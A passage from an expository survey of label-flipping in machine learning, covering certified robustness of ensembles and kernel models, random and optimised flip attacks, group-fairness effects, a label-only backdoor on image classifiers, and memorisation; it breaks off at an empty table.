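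Suppose ten sub-models vote 7 to 3 for "cat" over "dog". Each changed vote takes one from "cat" and gives one to "dog", so the lead shrinks by two. After two flips the vote is at worst 5 to 5. The prediction survives if ties go to "cat", but if ties go to "dog", the certified radius is only 1. In general, if the winning class $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the radius is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + t_{c'}\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

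where $t_{c'}$ is 1 if class $c'$ would win a tie against $c$ and 0 otherwise. Levine and Feizi number the classes and give ties to the lower number.

The proof requires that flipping a label can change only the sub-model trained on that example. The assignment of examples to parts must therefore depend only on the inputs. Training must also be deterministic, because otherwise a sub-model's vote could change between runs on the same labels. Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part before training and give each sub-model its own fixed random seed. The guarantee then covers the particular ensemble they trained, whereas most flipping experiments on networks describe only an average over seeds.

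With many parts, each sub-model has few labels to learn from. If the attacker can change only labels, the images are trustworthy, so Levine and Feizi let every sub-model learn from all the training images but only the labels in its own part. At least half of the CIFAR-10 test images then had a guarantee against more than 300 flips. Sharing the images is unsafe if the attacker can also insert or delete them, and without sharing, the guarantee covered only nine insertions or deletions. On images of the ten handwritten digits, the guarantee covered more than 600 flips, or 1% of the labels, for at least half of the test images, and accuracy without an attack was over 93%.

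The radius can never exceed half the number of sub-models, since that many changed votes can overturn even a unanimous decision. This encourages using as many parts as possible. CIFAR-10 can be split into 1,000 parts because each still has about 50 labels, but many data sets are much smaller. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, show that too many parts reduce accuracy on Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers linked by citations and divided into seven subjects. With 281 parts, each sub-model gets about four labels, fewer than there are subjects. Even with 80 parts, the ensemble's accuracy is about 40%, compared with 79% for a single model trained on all the labels.

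Gosch and colleagues address this by having each sub-model generate extra labels for itself. It copies its few labels to neighbouring papers along the citation links, trains on them, adds its most confident predictions as labels, and trains again. Each sub-model's extra labels come only from the labels in its own part, so a flipped label still changes at most one vote. The researchers report larger guarantees than earlier methods gave on such data, with competitive accuracy.

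### Exact certificates for very wide networks

Partition aggregation assumes that a single flip in any sub-model's part could change that sub-model's vote. This is often far too pessimistic, and the only way to improve on it is to analyse how the sub-model is trained. That is very hard for ordinary neural networks but possible in the limit of infinitely many neurons per layer.

The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by asking whether the same changes to a network's parameters would raise the output for both. Formally, it is the dot product of the output's gradients at the two inputs, averaged over random initial parameters:

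$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_j)\right]$$

In a very wide network, each parameter moves so little during training that these similarities hardly change. Training the network then amounts to fitting a kernel method with a fixed kernel. With one common loss function, that method is a support vector machine, which predicts the sign of $\sum_i y_i \alpha_i Q_{ti}$ for a test input $t$. Training chooses each weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a limit $C$.

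Sorting doesn't work here, because a flipped label changes the weights as well as the sign of its own term. Sabanayagam and colleagues found an exact answer in four steps:

1. They write the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks at most $r$ labels to flip so as to push the score as far as possible towards the opposite class, with the weights that training would produce on the altered labels.
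2. They replace the training by a set of equations and inequalities that hold exactly when the weights are optimal. This is possible because the training problem of a support vector machine is convex.
3. These conditions multiply unknown labels by unknown weights. Since a label can be only −1 or +1, they can express each product through a new variable and a few linear inequalities, without any approximation.
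4. They give the result to a standard solver for problems that mix whole numbers and continuous ones. If even the worst score keeps its original sign, no set of $r$ flips can change the prediction. Otherwise the solver has found a set that does.

The problem has a variable for every pair of training labels, so the method is practical for a few hundred labels at most. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore applied it to datasets with few labels, such as Cora-ML.

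Mohgaonkar and colleagues made the calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10 by using the strong regularisation mentioned earlier, which here means a very small $C$. If the absolute similarities between each training example and all the training examples sum to at most $1/C$, then every weight equals $C$ whatever the labels are, and sorting works again. But training then does little, because every training example votes for its own label with a strength given by its similarity to the test input. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that this is a weighted nearest-neighbour model, and report that accuracy remains competitive for such small values of $C$.

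### Ten sub-models or a thousand?

A certificate for a single network can also improve the guarantee for an ensemble. Suppose again that ten sub-models vote 7 to 3 and ties go to the current class, so an attacker must change three votes. If an exact analysis shows that the three easiest votes to change require 12, 18 and 25 flips, the attacker needs 55 flips and the prediction survives 54. Without this analysis, the guarantee would be only two flips. With more than two classes, the attacker has more options, such as moving a vote to a third class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues give an efficient way to find the combination of vote changes that needs the fewest flips.

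They tested this on CIFAR-10 with sub-models based on kernel regression, which corresponds to training a very wide network on squared error. With ten sub-models, each trained on 5,000 labels, the median certified radius was 219 flips. With 1,000 sub-models, the median was 173, and the exact analysis no longer helped because each sub-model had so few labels that a single flip was often enough to change its vote. The paper describes the ten-sub-model result as up to 26.5% more flips with a hundredth of the sub-models.

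The absolute numbers are less impressive next to earlier ones for the same images:

| Model | Certified flips on CIFAR-10 | Which images the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed linear classifier, Rosenfeld and colleagues | 175 | Half of all test images |
| Deep ensemble, Levine and Feizi | Over 300 | Half of all test images |
| 1,000 kernel sub-models, Mohgaonkar and colleagues | 173 | Half of the correctly classified test images |
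| 10 kernel sub-models with exact analysis, Mohgaonkar and colleagues | 219 | Half of the correctly classified test images |

Gosch and colleagues report an even higher figure, 392 flips, for a deep ensemble with 1,000 parts. The ten sub-models therefore beat a thousand sub-models of the same kind, but not the best existing ensemble. On handwritten digits, the median was 356 flips with 12 sub-models and 82 with 1,200, while Levine and Feizi had exceeded 600 in 2020.

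The last column of the table shows why the gap is wider than it looks. A median over correctly classified images doesn't depend on how many images the model gets right. The model that classifies everything as a cat is correct on a tenth of CIFAR-10, and its median radius on those images would be unlimited. In the figures for all test images, every mistake counts as a failure, so those figures are harder to achieve.

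The comparison also depends on regularisation. The 26.5% figure is for $\lambda = 100$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, one flip could easily change the vote of even a sub-model trained on many labels, and the median radius rose almost in proportion to the number of sub-models. The trend reversed somewhere between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$. Using many sub-models can therefore make up for each one being fragile, but a few are enough if each is robust.

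If each sub-model is robust, it may be better not to divide the data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that single models had much higher certified accuracy than ensembles of the same kind of model. For handwritten ones and sevens, a single kernel regression still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the number of flips where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

### Does any of this apply to an ordinary network?

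Levine and Feizi's guarantee of 300 flips doesn't apply to an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, because it would be false for many images. In the earlier experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, at most 35 flips were enough to bring the average margin of ordinary networks to zero for half of the test images. The ensemble is more robust than those networks. The same is true for the photographs of dogs and fish, where the undefended classifier could be attacked with 23 flips.

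Much of this robustness probably comes from learning the features without labels. An ordinary network uses its training labels to learn which properties of an image matter, so a flipped label can affect every layer. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Rosenfeld and colleagues and of Mohgaonkar and colleagues, a separate network first learned features from the images alone, so flipping labels could not change them. Mohgaonkar and colleagues then added an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, which could compute only linear functions of the features. Its kernel is essentially the dot product of two images' features. With a small $C$, the model in effect adds up the features of each class's training images and predicts the class whose total best matches the test image. The certificate is exact, but it covers a model much simpler than a typical neural network.

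With a probability that approaches 1 as the width $w$ grows, the output of a finite network differs from that of the kernel method, which describes the infinite-width case, by at most a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$. This expression shrinks slowly, from about 0.22 at a width of 1,000 to 0.014 at a width of a million, and the constant may be large. The certificate carries over only if the worst score after $r$ flips is further from zero than this difference. When $r$ is close to the exact radius, the worst score may be barely on the correct side of zero, so a finite network loses at least some of the guarantee. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore describe the certificate as incomplete for a network that is not wide enough.

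Philip Sosnin and colleagues take a more direct approach that doesn't need infinite width. Their method follows the training of a finite network step by step and computes a range for each parameter that contains every value the permitted flips could produce. If the predicted class still has the highest score for all parameters in these ranges, the permitted flips can't change the prediction. But the ranges widen with every step, and according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues they can become too wide to guarantee anything after a few training iterations, especially with more than two classes. When they applied the method to a single linear layer on the CIFAR-10 features, trained for only two passes over the data, its certified accuracy was well below that of their wide network.

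## How many flipped labels does it take to damage the whole model?

Flip sets and certificates apply to one prediction at a time. To damage the whole model, a single set of flips has to lower accuracy across all the test inputs. This usually takes many more flips, and the number depends heavily on whether they are random or deliberately chosen.

### Random flips when data are plentiful

Suppose that a fraction $q$ of all emails with a certain wording are spam, and that an experimenter flips each training label independently with probability $r$. Afterwards an email has the label "spam" either because it had that label and kept it, or because it had the label "genuine" and lost it. The fraction labelled "spam" is now

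$$q' = (1-r)\,q + r\,(1-q) = (1-2r)\,q + r$$

At $r = 0.3$, a fraction of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and a fraction of 0.2 becomes 0.38. Rearranging gives $q' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2r)(q - \tfrac{1}{2})$, so for any flip rate below one half, $q'$ stays on the same side of one half as $q$. A model that learns these fractions and predicts the more frequent label makes the same predictions as before, but with less confidence. At $r = 0.5$ the labels carry no information, and at higher rates every prediction reverses.

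*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends this to $K$ classes, with each flipped label equally likely to move to any of the other classes. The most probable class then stays the most probable at any flip rate below $(K-1)/K$, which is 90% for ten classes. For example, if 80% of the labels of one of the ten classes flip, 20% remain correct and each of the nine wrong labels gets about 8.9%.

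Some loss functions give a similar guarantee. One is the absolute difference between the label and the predicted probability, which adds up to 1 over the two possible labels. If the loss with the original label is $L$, the average loss after random flips is $(1-r)L + r(1-L)$, or $(1-2r)L + r$. This is the same formula with $L$ in place of $q$, and the parameters that minimise $L$ also minimise the new average. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that, for losses of this kind and a suitably limited family of models, the error rate approaches its noise-free value as the training set grows. The logarithmic loss that most classifiers use lacks this property, so flips may change the predictions of a model too simple to represent the true fractions.

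### What the formula leaves out

A real training set has a limited number of labels to average. For an input with $q = 0.9$, a vote among the five nearest neighbours goes against the more probable class 0.9% of the time. With 30% random flips, this rises to 22%. Using 25 neighbours lowers it to about 5%, and using 101 lowers it to about 0.05%, provided the training set has that many similar inputs. Random flips shrink the more probable class's lead by a factor of $1-2r$, and the number of labels needed to detect a lead grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. Detecting the lead therefore takes about 6 times as many labels when 30% are flipped, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%.

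More data doesn't help a model that copies individual labels. A classifier that uses only the single nearest neighbour will be wrong about 30% of the time after 30% random flips, even if all the original labels were correct. Priebe and colleagues therefore assume that the model's estimates of the class probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow. They cite proofs of this for some neural networks, including networks with more parameters than training examples, but the proofs require suitable initial parameters, step sizes and numbers of training steps. A network trained until it reproduces every wrong label may not meet these conditions. AdaBoost, which trains a sequence of simple models that each concentrate on the examples the earlier ones got wrong, also depends on how it is trained. It can tolerate heavy random noise with appropriate early stopping, but is very sensitive to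 noise without such a safeguard.

Flip rates that differ between classes can change predictions even with unlimited data. If annotators mark 40% of spam as genuine but never make the opposite mistake, $q$ becomes $0.6q$, which is below one half whenever $q$ is below 0.83. Emails of a type that is spam 70% of the time then look genuine. For flip rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the two classes, both below one half, Priebe and colleagues quote an older result in which the lowest achievable error grows by a factor of

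$$1 + \frac{2\,|\alpha - \beta|}{1 - 2\max(\alpha, \beta)}$$

This factor is 5 in the example. It is presented as the error that the model approaches, but it can only be an upper limit. If $q$ is 0.7 for every email, the error rises from 30% to 70%, a factor of 2.3.

The flip rate can also vary within a class. If annotators mislabel 60% of one rare kind of email and nothing else, the overall flip rate might be 1%, but the model will still learn the wrong answer for that kind. Buying more labels from the same annotators would repeat the mistake. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) takes its title from this dependence on where the flips fall. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) note that labels can be corrupted badly enough for a classifier to predict wrong answers with high confidence, and they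 use a small set of trusted labels to remedy this.

### A hundred random labels for each correct one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how much label noise neural networks can tolerate. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images, added more and more copies of them with random labels, and measured accuracy on clean test images. The table gives the results at the heaviest noise they tried. The share of wrong labels is slightly lower than the share of random ones because a random label is sometimes correct.

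| Images | Random labels per correct one | Share of wrong labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | 70% |

For ImageNet, a prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the five classes the network scores highest. The digits result is surprising because with ten classes, 90% wrong labels would leave nothing to learn. Simpler models lost more accuracy, and a network with no hidden layer dropped to about 40% accuracy on the digits.

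Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels without removing correct ones, so these figures are not flip rates from an ordinary experiment, where each wrong label replaces a correct one. They found that losing correct labels does more harm than adding wrong ones. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Including the random labels, the training set had to grow from 22,000 examples to 510,000, a factor of 23. The inverse-square rule predicts a factor of 21.5, since the correct class's lead shrank from 1/11 to 1/51.

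The standard digit dataset has 60,000 training images. Making 89% of the labels wrong through random flips would be like having about 600 correct labels with a hundred random ones for each, which by this reckoning is far too few to learn from. At 80%, it would be like having about 6,700 correct labels with eight random ones for each, which should be plenty. This fits the later results of Priebe and colleagues, who trained image classifiers on the digits and CIFAR-10 under random flips and found that accuracy fell very slowly until the flip rate was close to the 90% limit.

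The same image appeared many times with different labels, so the networks might have averaged the labels for each image. Rolnick and colleagues checked this with 2,500 correct labels and got nearly the same accuracy when the random labels were attached to other images. Their explanation is that the updates from random labels in a training batch point in different directions and mostly cancel, while the updates from correct labels add up. Larger batches did make the networks more robust. The researchers also picked the best learning rate for each noise level, and a practitioner would need some reliable labels to do the same.

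With twenty random labels for each correct one, favouring a particular wrong class made little difference on the digits until that class was nearly as common as the correct one. But all of these labels were generated randomly, and Rolnick and colleagues limit their conclusions to noise that is not designed to do harm.

### The same number of flips, chosen for damage

A support vector machine ignores training examples that lie well on the correct side of the boundary between the classes, but flipping the label of such an example gives it a strong influence on the boundary. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) is a preliminary study of what happens when an adversary uses a rule of thumb to choose which labels to flip.

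*Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) treats choosing which labels to flip as an optimisation problem. Its method looks for a set of flipped labels that the original model fits badly but a model trained on the flipped data fits well. Picking the most damaging labels one at a time works poorly because each flip moves the boundary and changes which flip would do the most damage next. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert also tried an exhaustive search for the best 20 flips among 300 labels, but gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

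They compared it with simpler strategies on artificial data, flipping 20 of 100 training labels each time. The table shows error rates on 800 test points. The linear model has a straight boundary, and the radial model can have a curved one.

| Pattern and model | No flips | Random | Nearest the boundary | Furthest from it | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
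| Straight, radial | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Curved, linear | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Curved, radial | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

In the first row, twenty random flips lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while twenty optimised flips lowered it by 20 points. But random flips nearly doubled the error in the last row. Flipping the labels nearest the boundary, as an annotator who gets the hard cases wrong would, did much less damage than flipping the labels of easy cases.

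Xiao and colleagues then measured, on ten real data sets, what share of the labels had to be flipped before the model did no better than chance. With 200 training examples, linear models fell to that level when 37% to 47% of the labels were flipped at random, depending on the data set, or 17% to 44% when the flips were optimised. For radial models, the ranges were 7% to 42% for random flips and 2% to 22% for optimised ones. The 2% is only about four labels, but that model was wrong on more than a third of the test examples before any flips.

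Optimising the flips also helped less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. Optimised flips were the most efficient on all ten data sets for radial models, but clearly so on only four for linear models. On several others, flipping the labels furthest from the boundary did slightly better, and on a data set of DNA sequences even random flips needed fewer labels than optimised ones (42.5% compared with 44.2%).

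Adding data helped linear models much more against random flips than against optimised ones. As the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples, the share of random flips needed moved closer to 50% on nine of the ten data sets, as the formula predicts, while the share of optimised flips needed fell on seven. An attacker who controls a fixed share of the labels can flip more of them as the data grow, and there is no reason for well-chosen flips to cancel out. For radial models, both shares generally rose. Xiao and colleagues also attacked a version of the support vector machine that Biggio and colleagues had modified to resist label noise. The modified version withstood random flips, but optimised flips still damaged it badly.

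### Ten types of model on one data set

If some types of model withstand flips better than others, choosing the right type would be an easy defence. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) compared ten types on 8,054 Windows malware samples from seven families. They flipped between 10% and 100% of the training labels in each family, in steps of ten percentage points. They call this an adversarial attack, but the flips were random.

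A support vector machine and a simple fully connected neural network were the most robust. The support vector machine's accuracy barely changed until more than 60% of the labels had flipped, fell slightly at 70%, and then collapsed. With seven classes, the theoretical limit on the share of flipped labels is 6/7, or about 86%, so these models came fairly close to it. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, was nearly as robust. A random forest, which averages the predictions of larger sets of trees, started with one of the highest accuracies but declined almost in a straight line up to 60% flips. Two image-recognition networks and two faster versions of gradient boosting, XGBoost and LightGBM, also did much worse than the most robust models. The remaining two models performed poorly even without flips.

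The ranking probably reflects these particular models more than their types. XGBoost and LightGBM are both forms of gradient boosting, yet they were far less robust than the basic version, which suggests that settings like tree size and the number of training rounds mattered a great deal. A tree that keeps splitting until each branch holds only a few examples will more or less copy their labels, much like a vote among very few neighbours. The models also received different inputs. Most used weighted frequencies of the program's instructions, while the image networks received the first 4,096 instructions as a picture.

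The data set limits the comparison further. Three families make up 97% of the samples, so a model could fail completely on the other four and lose only about three points of accuracy. Robustness to random flips also does not carry over to targeted ones. Support vector machines were among the best models here, but optimised flips seriously damaged them in the earlier study. Bhargava and Stamp leave targeted flips to future work.

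### Effects on particular groups

Label flips can change how a model's decisions differ between groups of people without much effect on overall accuracy. Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 applicants, 500 from each of two groups. After some flips, the model refuses 25 more applicants from one group and accepts 25 more from the other. The difference between the groups' acceptance rates changes by ten percentage points, but accuracy changes by at most five. If half of those 50 decisions were correct before, accuracy doesn't change at all.

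In *Label Flipping for Group Fairness*, a workshop paper at the database conference VLDB, Thandri and Pradhan (2025) flipped labels to close such gaps. They trained logistic regressions on data about credit, income, reoffending and police stops. For each model, they measured the gap as the share of a disadvantaged group that got a favourable prediction minus the same share for a privileged group. They then flipped training labels in different orders and recorded the gap after retraining.

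Random flipping closed the gap between the groups only after close to 50% of the labels had been flipped. At that point the labels carry almost no information, so the model treats the groups alike mainly because it has stopped learning anything from the data. Flipping the labels ranked highest by estimated influence on the gap closed it with fewer than 5% of the labels on most data sets. Further flips reversed the gap, so that the model favoured the previously disadvantaged group. On the data about reoffending, choosing a label by this ranking took 2.4 seconds, compared with 576 seconds when the model was retrained once for each candidate label.

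Thandri and Pradhan describe the selected labels as potentially mislabelled and treat the flips as corrections. But as with the flip sets for single predictions, a selected label may be influential without being wrong. By the time the gap had closed, accuracy had fallen by 4.8% to 44%, depending on the data and the method. This drop is hard to interpret, because a model trained on more accurate labels would score worse against biased test labels. Still, the result shows that a small share of the labels can control how a model treats a group, and anyone able to close a gap this way could presumably also widen it.

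### Hidden behaviour

Overall accuracy is an even weaker check when the damage appears only on inputs that the test set doesn't contain. In a backdoor attack, a model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain pattern. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can create a backdoor by changing only the training labels. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker must put the pattern into some of the training images.

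Changing 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels, without altering any images, made the retrained network give the attacker's answer for 99.4% of the test images that contained the pattern. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only 1.8%, which an operator could easily blame on careless labeling. These figures are averages over ten runs, and the attack also worked on other image datasets and types of network.

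People who buy labels from anonymous annotators often keep control of the images, but this result means that they can't rely on that for protection. The flip rate is also a poor guide to the damage. The 2% flipped here is far below the 82% wrong labels that Rolnick and colleagues' network tolerated on the same kind of images, but the effects of these flips added up instead of cancelling out.

### Reading a curve of accuracy against flip rate

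Experimenters often summarise a model's robustness by plotting test accuracy against the share of randomly flipped labels. A curve that stays flat up to a high flip rate shows that the model averages over many labels and that the training set has enough of them. If the error rises about as fast as the flip rate, the model is probably copying individual labels. The curve applies only to the training set size and settings used, as the different versions of gradient boosting show.

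A curve can be flat even when individual predictions depend on a few labels, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues with 30% random flips, because random flips almost never hit all of those labels. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues needed at most 35 targeted flips per image to change the prediction. At a random flip rate of 30%, the probability that 35 particular labels all flip in the same run is $0.3^{35}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-19}$. A second curve for targeted flips would better show the worst case, though only for the attacks that the experimenter tries.

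The training runs used to plot the curve can also be used to estimate the effects of individual labels. An experimenter who records which labels were flipped in each run, along with the margin on every test input, can compare the margins in runs where a given label was flipped with those in runs where it wasn't. The difference estimates that label's effect in a training set where many other labels are wrong too. Separating the effects of thousands of labels takes a very large number of runs, as it did for the datamodels. With fewer runs, the experimenter could flip labels in groups, such as all the labels from one annotator, and estimate each group's effect.

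## What do flipped labels reveal about memorisation?

A classifier that predicts "cat" for a training photograph of a cat may have learned what cats look like, or it may have stored the answer for that photograph. Flipping the photograph's label to "dog" before training helps distinguish these possibilities, because the other cats in the training set still favour "cat". If the model predicts "dog" for this photograph, it has stored something about the example itself.

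### Networks can fit labels that have no pattern

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random class and left the images and training settings unchanged. The images then carried no information about the labels, so a network could get more than about a tenth of the training labels right only by memorising them.

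| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

All four networks reached 100% training accuracy with the true labels, almost the same as with random labels. On ImageNet, a larger network reproduced 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes, without its settings being adjusted for the task. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

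Regularisation did not reliably stop networks from memorising random labels. With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, although AlexNet did not. On ImageNet, training accuracy was still about 90% with standard regularisation.

These results were a problem for existing explanations of why networks do well on new data. One explanation relies on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels of −1 and +1. If this measure is low, a model that fits its training labels must have found a real pattern, and theory guarantees that it will do nearly as well on new inputs. But these networks fit random labels almost perfectly, so the measure is close to its maximum and the theory gives no useful guarantee.

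### Patterns first, wrong labels later

A network that can memorise every label doesn't necessarily do so when there is a pattern to learn. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one pass over the data from each of 100 random starting points, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real labels, the network got many examples right in nearly every run or wrong in nearly every run. Error rates varied much less between examples when the labels were random. Real data therefore contain easy examples, which fit a pattern the network learns almost immediately.

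Arpit and colleagues also measured how complicated the learned function was. For each image, they searched for a very similar image that the network put in a different class. Such pairs are rare if the boundaries between classes are simple, and they were much more common in networks trained on noise than in networks trained on real data. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise, and that suitable regularisation can hinder memorisation without making the network worse on real data.

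*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) summarises an explanation from earlier work on wrong labels. Early in training, the correct labels dominate the overall gradient, so the network tends to predict the true class even for mislabelled examples. Later it fits the wrong labels too. This agrees with the earlier gradient formula for logistic regression. Once the model has learned the pattern, each correctly labelled example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, while each mislabelled one contributes nearly as much as it can.

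Recent image classifiers show the same order. In Li and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, about 40% of the human labels were wrong. The network's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after two passes over the data and with 0.6% after 40. The networks had already learned from other photographs, which probably helped them find the pattern quickly. However, a label learned late is not necessarily wrong. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the predictions disagreed with 8.8% of the labels after two passes even when all the labels were correct.

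### The memorisation score and its flip version

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned memorisation into a number for each training example. The memorisation score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[\hat{y}(x_i) = y_i \mid D] - \Pr[\hat{y}(x_i) = y_i \mid D \setminus i]$$

where $\hat{y}(x_i)$ is the model's prediction at input $x_i$, $D \setminus i$ is the training set without example $i$, and the probabilities are over training runs. A model that predicts the label just as often without the example hasn't memorised it. Feldman suggests a threshold such as 0.5 for treating a label as memorised.

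The score, averaged over examples and possible training sets, equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. The results of Zhang and colleagues therefore give rough averages. For Inception, the average score was about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. For the network with one hidden layer, it was about 0.49 and 0.89. Both networks fitted all the true labels, but the one with a single hidden layer must have memorised far more of them.

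Computing the score directly would require retraining without each example in turn. An experimenter can instead train many models on random subsets, as for the datamodels, and compare those trained on an example with those that weren't. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang describe estimators that are feasible for real image collections and, they report, essentially as accurate as leaving out one example at a time. The memorised examples included outliers and mislabelled images, as expected, but also images that significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images.

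A flipping experiment measures something slightly different, the change in the chance of predicting the new label $y'$ at the same input:

$$\mathrm{flip}(i, y') = \Pr[\hat{y}(x_i) = y' \mid D_{i \to y'}] - \Pr[\hat{y}(x_i) = y' \mid D]$$

Here $D_{i \to y'}$ is the training set with label $i$ flipped to $y'$. In least-squares regression, the corresponding quantity is the leverage. The table uses invented probabilities for photographs of cats.

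| Photograph and training | "Cat", original label | "Cat", example removed | "Dog", original label | "Dog", flipped label | Memorisation score | Flip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, long training | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Typical, stopped early | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Unusual, long training | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

In the first row, the model can learn to predict "cat" from the other cats without this image's label, but it stores the label "dog" when the label is flipped. The high flip score therefore shows only that the training procedure would store a wrong label. The second row has the same memorisation score, but flipping the label has almost no effect because training stopped before the model fitted the exceptions.

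The flip score in the third row combines the effect of removing the old label with the effect of adding the new one. Suppose the model predicts "dog" for this unusual photograph 60% of the time when the example is left out of training. Removing the label "cat" then raises the chance of "dog" from 0.03 to 0.60, and adding the label "dog" raises it from 0.60 to 0.95. The new label's memorisation score is only 0.35, because the model would often have predicted "dog" without it. Separating the two effects requires a third set of runs with the example removed.

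### When does memorisation help?

Feldman argues that a learning procedure can lose a lot of accuracy by ignoring labels that it can't predict from the other training examples, because many classes consist of a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from many angles and in many settings, and some combinations appear only once in a training set.

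Suppose a training set of $n$ photographs contains only one example of a certain kind. If that kind makes up about $1/n$ of all photographs, learning the example's label improves predictions for other photographs of the same kind. If the kind is so rare that it will hardly ever appear again, learning the label is useless. The training procedure can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to memorise the useless labels to be sure of learning the useful ones.

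Feldman's theorem puts a price on leaving such examples unfitted. For each one, the expected error on new inputs exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a kind of example. This is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once in the training set. In his numerical example, there are 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, and the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Then $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind, and a procedure that fails to fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%. (Multiplying 17% by 0.47 gives 8 points, but a guess among ten classes is presumably right now and then.)

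The result assumes that the labels of rare kinds are hard to predict from the other examples, that the procedure does not know the frequencies in advance, and that enough of those frequencies are around $1/n$. It also assumes that learning one example helps with others of the same kind, which Feldman calls coupling. He shows that coupling holds for some linear models and expects it to hold for neural networks.

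The argument for memorisation extends only partly to wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind and its label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the best policy is to memorise it, although some labels memorised this way will be wrong, and a wrong label itself never helps. If many similar examples have the correct label, memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm. The survey *SoK* (2023) concludes that in practice a mislabelled example can be statistically indistinguishable, during training, from a useful example of a rare group.

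*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* supports the argument with evidence from real images, where memorised examples helped with similar test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, proposing that memorised rare examples can also help a model combine features in new ways. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical data, and notes that memorisation can make a model worse when many labels are wrong.

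### Storing a wrong label without spreading it

The memorisation score measures a label's effect only on the input that carried it. A network could in principle predict "dog" for one mislabelled cat and "cat" for every other cat, including very similar ones. Alternatively, the wrong label could change the network's predictions for similar photographs too. The experimenter can tell these cases apart by measuring accuracy on new inputs as well as on the flipped examples.

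When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, their networks still fitted every training label, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So the networks kept using the remaining pattern in the data, but memorising the random labels also affected their predictions on other images. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) likewise concludes that memorising wrong labels significantly degrades test performance in typical settings.

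The size of the effect varies widely. Li and colleagues trained networks until the networks had fitted nearly all the wrong labels, then removed the examples their detection method flagged and trained again. The table shows results for one type of network on CIFAR-10.

| Wrong labels | Share of labels | Test accuracy after fitting them | Test accuracy after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
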